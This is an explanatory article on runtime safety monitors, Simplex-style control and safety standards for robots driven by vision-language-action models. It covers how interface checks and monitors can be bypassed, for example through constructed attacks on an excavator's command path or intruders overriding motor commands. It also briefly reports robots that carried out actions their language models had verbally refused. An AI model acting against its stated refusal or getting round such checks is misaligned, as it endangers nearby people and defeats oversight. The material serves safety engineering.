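# Runtime safety monitors and safety-rated controllers for AI-driven robots

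## From an AI model's output to robot motion

A runtime safety monitor checks a robot, its surroundings or its control software during operation, and can slow the robot, stop it or switch it to simpler behaviour. A safety-rated controller is a separate, much simpler computer that can limit or stop the machine no matter what commands the rest of the software sends. Factories have relied on safety-rated equipment for decades, for instance to halt a press when someone opens its gate.

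Engineers used to program the motions of robot arms and warehouse vehicles by hand, and could predict what the machine would do. In a growing number of robots, a learned model now produces the motions from camera images, and no known method of testing or proof covers everything such a model might output. Engineers usually accept that the model stays unverified and put components they can verify between it and the motors.

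The model is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot actions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, uses the instruction "move to the target pallet" as its worked example. On a warehouse robot, this instruction passes through several computers before the wheels turn.

### The command path

Much of the processing runs on an edge controller, a computer on or beside the robot that runs control or AI software without depending on a remote server. The rates here are approximate and vary between robots.

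| Stage | What it passes on | Times per second | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | A goal point, or a short list of future actions | 1–10 | Remote server, or edge controller with a graphics processor |
| Planner | Waypoints, then a speed and a turning rate | 20–50 | Usually the edge controller |
| Motion controller | A speed for each wheel | 50–200 | Real-time controller on the robot |
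| Motor drive | Current through the motor windings | Thousands | The drive's own processor |
| Wheels | Motion, and sensor readings of it back up the path | Continuous | – |

The model is slow because it is large. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model takes in the latest images and the text and returns a "chunk" of 10 to 50 future actions. The robot carries out these actions in order before the next call. The model π0, for example, runs once every half second. Humanoids have the same division between slow and fast layers, but at higher rates. In the Helix system, the large model runs 7–9 times a second and the small model it steers runs 200 times a second, according to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026).

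For a vehicle, the model's output is often a place to drive to. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation system in which a model with seven billion parameters marks one pixel in the camera image as the next goal, nominally twice a second. A much smaller model uses that goal and fresh images to produce 32 waypoints, 30 times a second, and a conventional tracking controller follows them. In tests on real robots, including a small wheeled one, both models ran on a remote server, and the large one still took about 0.7 seconds to mark a goal.

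Many mobile robots use conventional software to turn a path into velocity commands. Nav2's *Controller Server*, part of an open-source navigation package for the Robot Operating System (ROS), does this 20 times a second by default. Another program can smooth the commands to stay within the robot's motion limits and send them out more often. The package description on ROS Index gives the example of commands that arrive 20 times a second and leave 100 times a second.

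The motion controller then converts the velocity into commands for the drives. For a two-wheeled robot to travel at speed *v* while turning at rate *ω*, with its wheels a distance *b* apart, the right wheel must run at *v* + *ωb*/2 and the left at *v* − *ωb*/2. Each drive compares the required speed with the measured speed of its motor and adjusts the current. The drives receive only these two speeds, which don't identify the pallet, the aisle or the person who gave the order.

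Delay builds up between the camera image and the robot's motion. Oishi and Ito (2026), in *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data*, give unusually complete timings for a 1/14-scale forklift. Their model runs on a ground computer with two graphics cards, takes about 100 milliseconds to compute and starts a new run every 200 milliseconds. Each run produces twenty commands for throttle, steering and fork height, spaced 20 milliseconds apart. To allow for the delay, the small onboard computer skips the first ten and applies the other ten. Every command the forklift carries out is therefore based on images 200 to 400 milliseconds old. A full-sized vehicle moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel nearly half a metre in 400 milliseconds. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) is mainly concerned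 with this delay, because a manoeuvre among moving pedestrians that was safe when the model began computing may be unsafe by the time it finishes.

Faster, lower layers partly compensate for this, but not enough to protect people. Wei's team found that their small model could handle slightly misplaced goals but not badly wrong ones, especially near obstacles. When they placed simulated pedestrians along the route, the success rate fell from 64.3% to 37.2%, and the system scored 35.4% on their measure of collisions with people, even though the small model received fresh images throughout.

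### The safety controller and its separate path

A robot that works near people needs a second path from sensor to motor that shares as little as possible with the command path. On a warehouse vehicle, this path typically starts with a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor around the robot and measures the distance to whatever it hits. The scanner reports to the safety controller. If someone enters the protected zone, the safety controller cuts the power that lets the motors produce torque. It uses its own connection to the drives, so it doesn't have to send a request to the planner or the motion controller. It also doesn't need to recognize objects such as pallets.

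A safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase risk, such as stopping the robot when a person comes too close. Following the path smoothly is useful, but it is not a safety function. A part is safety-rated if its makers have designed and assessed it to keep its rate of dangerous failure below a limit set by a functional safety standard. A fault that keeps the scanner from detecting a person counts as dangerous, but one that halts the robot unnecessarily does not, although it costs money.

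Engineers rate the reliability of a safety function on two scales. The performance level (PL) comes from ISO 13849-1 and has five steps, from a, the lowest, to e. The safety integrity level (SIL) comes from IEC 61508 and its counterpart for machinery, IEC 62061, and a higher number means a more reliable function. The level a function needs depends on how badly and how easily its failure could hurt someone. Either rating applies to the whole function, from the scanner to the switch that removes power, so a highly rated controller cannot make up for an input camera that isn't safety-rated.

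The motion controller and the edge controller usually have no safety rating, and software doesn't acquire one by doing a job similar to that of a rated device. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, for example, reads sensor data directly, bypasses the planner, and slows or stops the robot when a collision is imminent. Its developers compare it to a certified scanner connected to a certified robot controller, but note that it runs on an ordinary processor, works with any form of sensor, and provides no hard real-time safety certification. It may well prevent accidents, but nobody has established how often it will fail to prevent them.

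Most mobile robots also have a command timeout, which stops the wheels when commands stop arriving. The timeout checks only that a command arrived recently, as a ROS developer notes in the forum post *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, so it does not block a wrong command that arrives on time.

### Safe, permitted and reliable

Discussions of robot safety often conflate three questions: whether the motion is physically safe, whether it is permitted, and whether the model is working reliably. A product with a "safety check" may address only one of them.

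Suppose the model sends the robot at walking pace down aisle 7, the shortest way to the pallet. The motion is physically safe because the aisle is empty and the robot can stop well within the distance its scanner covers. It is not permitted, because the shift manager closed the aisle an hour ago for a stock count. Nobody can yet tell whether the model has picked out the right pallet, because an electrician changed the lamps overnight and the camera images no longer resemble the training data. If the manager reopens the aisle and a worker then steps out from behind a rack, the motion becomes permitted but unsafe, and the model's choice of pallet is still in doubt.

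An example from Or, who heads a company in this field, shows how to calculate whether a robot has room to stop. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres: 0.30 during the delay, 0.45 under braking, and the margin. If an obstruction means the sensors can reliably confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the robot should not make the move, even if the route is sensible and the model's confidence is high.

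A robot's motion can pass every physical check and still be unauthorised. For example, an excavator can tip its load smoothly, within every mechanical limit, onto a site that the operator has closed. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on the command interface of a simulated excavator that can take its tasks from a language model. Of the 552 attacks the researchers constructed, 504 could produce an unauthorised motion. A gate that checked only the physics let through all 504, the same number as no gate at all. Because the researchers wrote the attacks, the count does not show how often unauthorised motions would happen on a building site.

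Unreliable behaviour can also go undetected. Oishi and Ito trained one variant of their forklift model without the extra task of recognising which step of the job it was on. That variant succeeded in 39% of its 18 trials, compared with 100% for the full model. Its most common failure, which a laser scanner would not have detected, was carrying the pallet to the wrong coloured zone or some other unintended place.

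The information each check needs affects where it can go. Distances and speeds are available all the way down to the drives. Authorisation is the decision that a particular action is permitted now, for this robot, place and task. It depends on orders and site rules that no sensor measures. A check at the bottom of the command path can therefore enforce a closed aisle only if something further up has tied the permission to the motion, for example with a lease, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one specific motion. Judging the model's reliability requires access to its inputs, outputs or internal signals.

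### The Simplex pattern and the no-bypass condition

Simplex is an established architecture for using a controller that engineers do not trust. They developed it to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks and describes its three parts. A high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety normally runs the machine. A safe controller provides a much simpler fallback, such as a halt procedure. A monitor evaluates the state of the system and selects which controller's output reaches the motors.

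On the warehouse robot, the model and its planner would be the high-performance controller, and the fallback might be to brake to a standstill without leaving the lane. The fallback must be simple enough for engineers to verify over a defined range of conditions, and it does not need to be able to find pallets. Some designs also use a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one, and switch to the fallback only for more serious problems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority, because the model contributes its skill but its commands take effect only while the monitored conditions hold.

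Stopping is not always an adequate fallback. In one experiment, Nesti's team had a neural network balance a pole upright on a motor-driven arm. Cutting the power would drop the pole, so their safe controller was a conventional balancing controller. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, twice as often as the control loop, and also checked that the network was still delivering fresh output. This check was useful because the slowest round trip to the neural network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

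Simplex describes how control passes between components but does not by itself make any of them safety-rated. In the team's other experiment, with a small rover, the safe controller and the monitor ran under a cut-down version of Linux on the same chip as the neural network. This setup is reasonable for a research prototype, but a vehicle that works among people would still need a safety controller with its own scanner beneath it.

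The pattern also assumes that the AI model has no route to the motors, through wiring or software, except through the monitor's check. Without this no-bypass condition, the monitor's choice might not determine what the motors receive. The rover met the condition with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer between separate operating systems. The safe side had sole use of the laser scanner and the link to the motors. The AI side had the camera and the wireless connection, and could only place a proposed command in shared memory for the safe side to read. Because the safe side took the distance measurements itself, a fault or an intruder on the AI side could not simply feed it false ones.

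Heydari Shahna and colleagues rely on the same condition for their excavator. They call it an "exclusive actuator-command sink", a single point that every actuator command must pass through. Their proof that each motion starts only with valid approval assumes that this point exists, and their attacker has no direct access to the actuators. Anyone who relies on that proof for a real machine has to make the assumption true in hardware.

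Oishi and Ito's forklift has no such point. The only hand-written logic that ran during operation was a fork-height threshold that changed the model's prompt. The onboard computer applied the model's throttle commands directly. This does little harm at 1/14 scale, and the researchers leave safety constraints to future work on full-sized trucks.

On a full-sized robot, the condition is easy to break by accident, for example through a maintenance port on the drive, a second network route, or a remote-control mode left on by mistake. Cutting power to the motors guards against all of these, because no command can drive an unpowered motor. This protection holds only if the AI computer can neither restore the power nor change the safety controller's settings.

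## Why checks on software interfaces are not enough

The safety controller acts close to the motors. Most of the controls that companies already use for AI agents act much further up, at the software interface where an agent's request enters another program. A language model can call a function named "drive to bay 4" in the same way that it calls one named "send invoice", so it is tempting to govern both alike. Interface governance is a convenient name for these controls, which take four common forms:

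- A prompt filter reads an instruction and blocks it if the wording looks harmful.
- A tool permission lists the functions that an agent may call.
- An API policy limits what a permitted call may contain, such as the destination or the maximum speed. (An API is the set of commands that a program accepts from other programs.)
- Approval before execution means that a person or a second program must accept the plan before the robot starts.

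Checks on software interfaces have become more precise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises "front-loaded" authorisation, in which someone approves a whole tool or account before work begins, without knowing which calls the agent will make. Some newer systems check each call, including its arguments, as it happens. Such a check could let a warehouse robot drive to bay 4 but not bay 5, and only below a set speed.

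When software issues an invoice, checking the call to the interface is nearly the same as checking the action, but a robot's motion begins after the call and can last for minutes. A harmless instruction can produce a dangerous motion, the robot's model of its surroundings can be wrong, conditions can change while it moves, and a command can reach the motors by a route the interface does not cover.

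### Harmless instructions, dangerous motions

A prompt filter examines the words of an instruction, which determine little of the robot's motion. "Put the bottle in the rack" doesn't specify how hard the arm may push or what it may knock over on the way. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 24 robot models on ordinary tasks in simulation and scored each run against limits on contact force, joint torque, the tilt of carried objects and the movement of other objects nearby. On tabletop tasks, 15 models succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet each exceeded at least one limit in 18–28% of its runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38–56% of each model's successful runs exceeded a limit.

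The tasks were harmless, so even a perfect prompt filter would have allowed all these runs. The simulated rooms contained no people, and a run counted as unsafe if the robot pushed a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres or if a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, so the percentages do not measure injuries. A small pilot on a real arm also produced runs that were successful but unsafe.

An API policy can limit motion more directly, because it can cap a speed or force that appears in a call. But many vision-language-action models output a stream of small movements instead of calls, so the policy has no named function to permit or refuse. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a robot governance layer that works on named skills such as grasping, and they acknowledge this limit. For models that produce continuous movements, they suggest restricting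 velocities or the workspace instead, which amounts to checking the motion itself.

### When the robot's picture of the world is wrong

A check can apply its rules correctly and still approve a dangerous motion if the information it received was wrong. In a silent failure, as Or calls it, the robot acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world, and no component crashes or reports an error. Typical causes are a drifting sensor, a blocked view, and surroundings unlike those in the training data.

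Or's formal definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "failure". A silent failure occurs when the check authorises an action and at least one of these statements is true:

- The check would have refused the action if it had known the true state of the world.
- The evidence available at the time was too weak to justify the motion.

Under the second condition, a robot that drives into an aisle it cannot see has failed even if the aisle is empty. Engineers can look for such failures in the robot's logs without waiting for a collision. The first condition is harder to apply outside a simulator because nobody has a complete record of the true state.

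The warehouse robot with the instruction "move to the target pallet" shows how such a failure gets through. If *v* is the robot's speed, *τ* the delay before it brakes, *a* its braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin, the distance it needs is

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* + *m*

For the robot in the earlier calculation, this is 0.95 metres at 1.2 metres per second, but its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. An out-of-date map still shows the aisle as open, so the model proposes a shortcut through it. The table shows how the command fares at each check in Or's account and at an added tool permission check.

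| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The words "move to the target pallet" | Passes, because the request is harmless |
| Tool permission | Whether this robot may drive in this aisle | Passes, if the aisle is open for work |
| Motion controller | Whether the command suits the free space on the map | Passes, because the old map shows clear floor |
| State check | Whether current sensor data support the map | Missing |

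Human approval wouldn't necessarily help. A supervisor who approved the route from a screen showing the same old map would make the same mistake.

The missing check subtracts the possible sensor error from the measured clearance and compares the remainder with *d*. For example, if the sensors measure 0.9 metres and could be wrong by 0.1, the check compares 0.8 metres with *d*. In Or's general version, which covers any kind of limit, the check considers every state of the world consistent with the evidence and authorises the action only if it stays within the limits in all of them. As the map ages or the view gets worse, the range of possible states grows, and a command that passed a moment ago may now fail.

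A robot that fails the check may be able to slow down instead of stopping. At 1 metre per second the same robot needs only 0.76 metres, so it could continue at that speed. A fixed speed cap in an API policy cannot adjust in this way, because the right limit depends on how far the sensors can see at that moment.

The stopping arithmetic is standard, but Or's broader claim that no existing family of safety methods covers the whole decision has less support. It comes from a selective literature review with no new experiments, and Or's company, STATE16, works in this field. Or does name evidence that would weaken the claim, such as tests showing that prompt filters, low-level safety filters or the model's own confidence reliably prevent silent failures across many kinds of robot.

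### When conditions change during the motion

An approval can be correct when someone gives it and wrong ten seconds later. At 1.2 metres per second, a robot takes 25 seconds to drive down a 30-metre aisle, and a worker can step out from behind a rack at any point.

Qin and colleagues tested what happens after approval, using a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. An AI agent requested one of six skills, and the governance layer checked the request, monitored the motion and chose a recovery action if something went wrong. The researchers compared this layer with five alternatives. One had no checks, one applied fixed rules before the motion, and one relied on safety checks inside each skill. They modelled the other two on the published systems AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard, which screens a robot's plans. Their version of RoboGuard checked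 each request twice, with tighter force and speed limits the second time.

Each method went through 1,000 randomised trials. In half of them, the agent attempted an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, the simulator introduced a problem while the robot was moving, such as excessive force or a person coming close.

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Problems detected during motion | Unsafe motion continued | Successful recovery |
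|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Qin and colleagues' layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Three methods tie at 96.2% because they apply the same admission and policy rules to the same requests. Their results differ once motion starts because only one of them has a component that monitors the robot during motion. The researchers' versions of AutoRT and RoboGuard lack this component, so they could only score 0%. The paper's abstract compares 61.3% detection with 0% and omits the 35.1% that the checks inside each skill achieved.

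The 61.3% detection rate largely reflects a setting in the simulation. For each problem, a random draw determines whether the monitor detects it, with no analysis of camera or force data. The probability of detection is set to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the type of environment. These probabilities average 60%, close to the reported rate. The researchers say this openly, and show that detection rises to 96.4% when they set the probability to 100%. When they set it to zero, the monitor detected nothing, yet unsafe motion continued in only 79.6% of cases, so some of the improvement in the table must have a cause other than detection.

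The layer did worst on the problem that matters most for injuries, detecting only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. By design, the monitor responded to people only under the shared-space setting, one of four environment settings, so it would not have reacted to someone who walked up to a robot running under another setting. A safety controller that keeps the robot a minimum distance from people should not depend on a setting like this in the task software.

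Simulating a software layer also leaves out much of what determines whether a real robot stops in time. The checks before each motion took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases, and the researchers estimate that message passing on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. Both figures are far smaller than the quarter-second delay in Or's example, which covers the whole path from perception to control. The simulation doesn't account for worn brakes, dirty lenses or a person hidden behind a pallet, and it doesn't establish how often the layer itself would fail. The design halts all actions by default if the layer crashes, but on a real machine another component would have to carry out that halt.

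The experiment shows that a check completed before the robot starts moving cannot respond to anything that happens afterwards. It does not estimate how well a monitor would perform in a warehouse.

### Other routes to the motors

An interface check covers only the commands that pass through that interface. Qin and colleagues prove that no request in their design can reach the robot unchecked, but the proof assumes that no command can bypass the checking layer. They also audited 240,000 logged decisions and found no exceptions with the layer in place. This confirms that the simulator worked as designed, but the log could not contain a command that bypassed the layer.

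The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, warns that an intruder with enough access to a robot's software could override motor commands without attacking the AI model. A prompt filter and a list of tool permissions would not stop this. The article also cites research in which robots controlled by language models carried out actions they had verbally refused. Checking the model's written or spoken answer therefore does not replace checking the command the motion controller receives.

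### What physical checks cannot recognise

Interface governance is still necessary, because a safety controller can enforce limits on speed, force and distance, but a slow and gentle action can still do harm. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of AI-driven robots, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler with a motion that might satisfy every limit on speed and contact force. They argue that existing safety standards deal only with immediate harm on impact, and that the same instruction can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another.

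Physical checks also miss motions that are safe but unauthorised, such as the drive down the closed aisle. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that carries medicine to a different nurse station from the one its operator authorised.

Experiments on a real robot arm suggest that a model's physical skill carries over easily to harmful tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) trained the model π0 on safe tasks only, then gave it matching unsafe instructions. In one group of tasks, for example, the safe and unsafe versions called for the same kind of hand-over. The model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. With examples of refusal added to its training, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the unsafe ones.

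This is a large improvement on five groups of tasks, but it came from retraining the model, and a model's own refusal is not an independent check. The researchers also caution that a low completion rate doesn't always mean the model refused, because in longer tasks it sometimes began the harmful procedure and then dropped something.

External checks can also help. Qin and colleagues cite a published result in which RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. In their own simulation, an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval. However, the simulator granted or withheld approval at random, so the test shows that the gate works but not whether a busy supervisor would make good decisions. Filters that check only wording have a more basic weakness. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) found that text filters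 missed much of the harm that requests implied but did not state, and that the robot models tested could not refuse a request.

Some security specialists want to give permissions a much larger role. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that identity and access management, the systems that establish who is acting and what they may do, becomes safety infrastructure once AI agents control physical equipment. According to Kolhe, the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, similarly holds that authorisation becomes a fundamental part of the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use). Kolhe leads the AI-agent security business at Okta, which sells identity software, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

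Kolhe's main example is a water treatment plant, where the agent should have explicit limits on reservoir level and pressure and should refer anything outside them to a person. A compromised agent with only a broad permission to "manage water systems" could raise the chlorine to toxic levels without exceeding that permission. A well-written permission would help in this case, unlike a laser scanner. But the article gives no failure rate for the software that enforces the permission, so "safety infrastructure" in this sense does not mean safety-rated.

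Permissions written for office software also last too long for a moving machine. Kolhe recommends that permissions for physical operations expire after 5 to 60 minutes. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second can travel 360 metres in five minutes, and in that time the site manager can close an aisle that was open when the permission began. Heydari Shahna and colleagues instead tie each permission for their excavator to one exact motion and keep checking it while the machine moves.

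## Which standards and laws apply to which robot

Published standards set the failure limits that a control must meet to be safety-rated. Which standards apply to a robot depends on the type of machine, where it works and who can come near it. Whether an engineer programmed the motions or a learned model proposes them makes little difference to which standards apply. It matters much more if a learned model also has to detect people or trigger the stop, and the rules for that case are still incomplete.

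### Choosing by robot type and place of use

A builder or buyer can narrow the choice in five steps:

1. Establish who can come near the robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the main standard for industrial arms, applies only in workplaces closed to the public, where everyone allowed in is a working adult.
2. Check what happens when the power goes off. A wheeled vehicle stands still, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over.
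3. Identify what moves. Arms and mobile bases have separate international standards, and a robot with both may need both.
4. Look at the finished installation. The gripper, the objects it carries and the machines around it can add hazards that the robot's manufacturer could not assess.
5. List the countries of sale and use, because they determine the legal duties.

| Robot and place of use | Product standard | Status | Main limits |
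|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm and the cell around it | ISO 10218-1 for the arm, ISO 10218-2 for the cell; ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 in the United States | Published in 2025 | Not for homes, public spaces or medical use; does not cover the hazards of a moving base |
| Driverless truck or mobile robot in a workplace | ISO 3691-4; R15.08 series in the United States | Published | ISO 3691-4 is not for areas open to people unaware of the hazards |
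| Service robot in a home or among the public | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition covers personal care robots; ISO began a revision to cover service robots more widely | Not for industrial or medical robots |
| Humanoid or other balancing robot in a workplace | ISO 25785-1 | In development, with publication planned for about May 2028 | No dedicated international standard until then |

A warehouse robot that moves pallets is a driverless truck, so ISO 3691-4 applies to it. If its owner adds an arm to pick up boxes, ISO 10218 covers the arm but not the hazards of mobility, whatever kind of mobile platform carries it. The integrator, the company that assembles the finished system, has to apply both standards and look for hazards that neither machine has alone. For example, an outstretched arm might reach past the zone that the vehicle's scanner protects. The American R15.08 series treats a mobile robot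 and its arm as one machine.

A robot can also fall outside its standard when it moves to a different area. ISO 3691-4 covers a vehicle that works among trained staff, carrying medicine between locked storerooms, but not the same vehicle in a corridor open to visitors, who don't know its hazards. A company that moves a robot from a warehouse to a supermarket floor therefore needs a new assessment, even if neither the hardware nor the model has changed.

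Some machines belong to none of these groups. The starting point for an autonomous excavator is ISO 17757, which covers earth-moving and mining machines, and the starting point for farm machinery is ISO 18497.

### How the product standards use the general ones

Machinery safety standards come in three types. Type A covers principles for all machines, type B covers one aspect of safety on many machines, and type C covers one kind of machine. ISO 10218-1 is a type-C standard. According to its introduction, it takes precedence over type-A and type-B standards wherever they differ, for machines built to it.

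Product standards rely on four general ones for their methods:

- ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce risk. The designer identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Removing a hazard by design comes first, then safeguards such as fences and scanners, and only then warnings and instructions.
- ISO 13849-1 provides a method for designing a safety function and working out its PL.
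- IEC 62061 provides an alternative method, which results in a SIL.
- IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. Makers of scanners, safety controllers and chips often use it to develop their products.

For the warehouse robot, the risk assessment under ISO 12100 will identify running someone over as a hazard. ISO 3691-4 requires a function that detects people and sets the performance level it must reach. The builder then uses ISO 13849-1 to show that the scanner, the safety controller and the switch that removes motor power together reach this level. The scanner's manufacturer may have developed its electronics and software under IEC 61508.

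The European listing of ISO 10218-1 links it to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, so a builder who plans to reuse an assessment based on an earlier edition should check whether that assessment is still valid.

If no type-C standard fits the robot, the general standards still apply, but the builder has to work out which safety functions the robot needs and how reliable each must be, without a list that experts have agreed on. Makers of humanoids are in this position now.

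### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, replacing the 2011 edition after nearly eight years of work. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for companies that build robots into working installations. The changes matter for AI-driven robots, although the scope of Part 1 does not mention AI.

The new edition of ISO 10218 makes explicit many functional safety requirements that the 2011 edition left implied, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 now has a mandatory annex on safety functions. Part 1's main text covers emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. The distance limit is especially useful when a learned model chooses the speed, because it keeps the robot from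 moving too fast to stop within the set distance.

Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements. Class I is for small robots that can exert little force, and an annex describes how to measure each arm's maximum force. Most conventional industrial arms are in Class II. The class depends on what the hardware can do, so a manufacturer can't move a powerful arm into Class I by training its model to use less force.

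New cybersecurity requirements apply where an intrusion could affect safety. For example, an attacker who raised a speed limit stored in the safety controller could defeat a safety function that still worked as designed. The requirements cover only industrial robot safety, so meeting them does not show that a company has secured its AI model or customer data.

The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Part 1 describes three capabilities that a robot may have for this purpose:

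- Hand-guided control lets a person lead the arm by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people for it to stop in time.
- Power and force limiting keeps any contact below set limits.

Most of the former specification went into Part 2, because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the whole installation. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife. For this reason, ISO has replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". If a robot takes instructions in plain language, its integrator has to decide in advance which tools and objects it may pick up, or the assessment will not cover what it does.

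ISO 10218-1 does not apply to consumer products, to service robots that the public can approach, or to medical, healthcare, military, police, underwater and space robots. It also excludes lifting or transporting people, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites, underground work, inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, and robots manufactured before its publication. Some summaries give a different list, so it is safer to read the scope clause itself. For example, the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* still gives remotely operated manipulators as an example of an excluded robot, but the English text of the new scope does not list them.

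In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade association, publishes the national version, which was still in preparation when the ISO edition appeared. By October 2026, Mattalian (2026) had interviewed an A3 leader about ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 and other subjects in *Q&A*.

### Voluntary standards and legal duties

Companies have to follow an ISO standard only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it, but in practice many have little choice. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law, but companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification.

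In the European Union, machinery legislation imposes essential health and safety requirements. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. Older guides may give 14 January, the date in the regulation's original text, but IBF Solutions notes that a later correction changed it.

Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but then has to show that the machine meets those requirements without the help of this presumption.

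ISO 10218:2025 currently has this advantage only until 20 January 2027. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the standard to the list on 7 September 2026, but it also repeals the whole list when the old directive ends on that January date. A company that plans to sell a robot after that should check whether the Commission has listed the standard under the new Regulation. If not, the standard is still a sound technical basis, but it no longer gives the presumption.

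Legally, a robot arm without a task is partly completed machinery. The integrator who adds a gripper, a workpiece and a control program usually becomes the legal manufacturer of the complete machine, and is then responsible for the behaviour of its AI model, even if another company supplied it.

The United States has no federal workplace rule specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and general rules on machine guarding also apply. An inspector can use a published standard such as R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, so a standard can matter in a legal dispute even when no law made it compulsory.

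### Whether a learned component may perform a safety function

The warehouse robot's AI model has no safety function. Some builders would like to let a learned camera system detect people, because it could tell a person from a pallet and slow the robot only when necessary. The learned system would then perform a safety function.

The traditional standards give little support for assessing learned components. Under these standards, developers specify what the software must do and then verify it against that specification. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so no written specification covers everything it does. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. This recommendation covers only fault correction, and the edition has no method for assessing a learned detector of people.

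*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a technical report of 2024 on functional safety and AI, offers a way to classify the problem. It distinguishes uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function:

- At usage level A, the AI is part of the system that performs the safety function.
- At level B, developers use AI as a tool to create that system.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
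- At level D, separation and other controls keep the AI from affecting it.

A model that only proposes routes fits level C if it often sends the robot straight at people, so that the scanner has to stop it. The model then affects safety indirectly, because the safety function may have to act more often than the designers assumed. To justify level D, a builder would need to limit the model's behaviour as well as keep it away from the safety controller.

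The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A small network that answers one narrow question about a fixed scene might qualify for Class II. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters would probably belong in Class III, which is a strong reason to keep it out of the safety function.

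*TR 5469* is a technical report, which contains guidance rather than requirements, so a product cannot conform to it as it can to ISO 13849-1. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, with requirements, further guidance and worked examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so a designer should check whether the final parts have been published before citing them in a contract.

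Vendors may also refer to UL 3115, an outline of investigation for products that contain AI, from the American certification group UL. An outline of investigation is a set of criteria that a certifier can use before a full consensus standard exists. A certificate of this kind does not by itself give a stop function a PL or SIL, so a buyer should ask which function the assessors examined and what failure rate they accepted.

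### EU rules for AI in safety functions

The EU Machinery Regulation allows learned safety components, but manufacturers may not approve them alone. A notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, must take part in the assessment even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. This requirement covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

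The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a component that keeps learning after sale. Most robot models stop learning before delivery, and it is debatable whether machine learning during development brings them under the rule. A manufacturer who wants a frozen network to perform a safety function would be wise to ask a notified body early whether the rule applies, because a wrong guess could invalidate the whole assessment.

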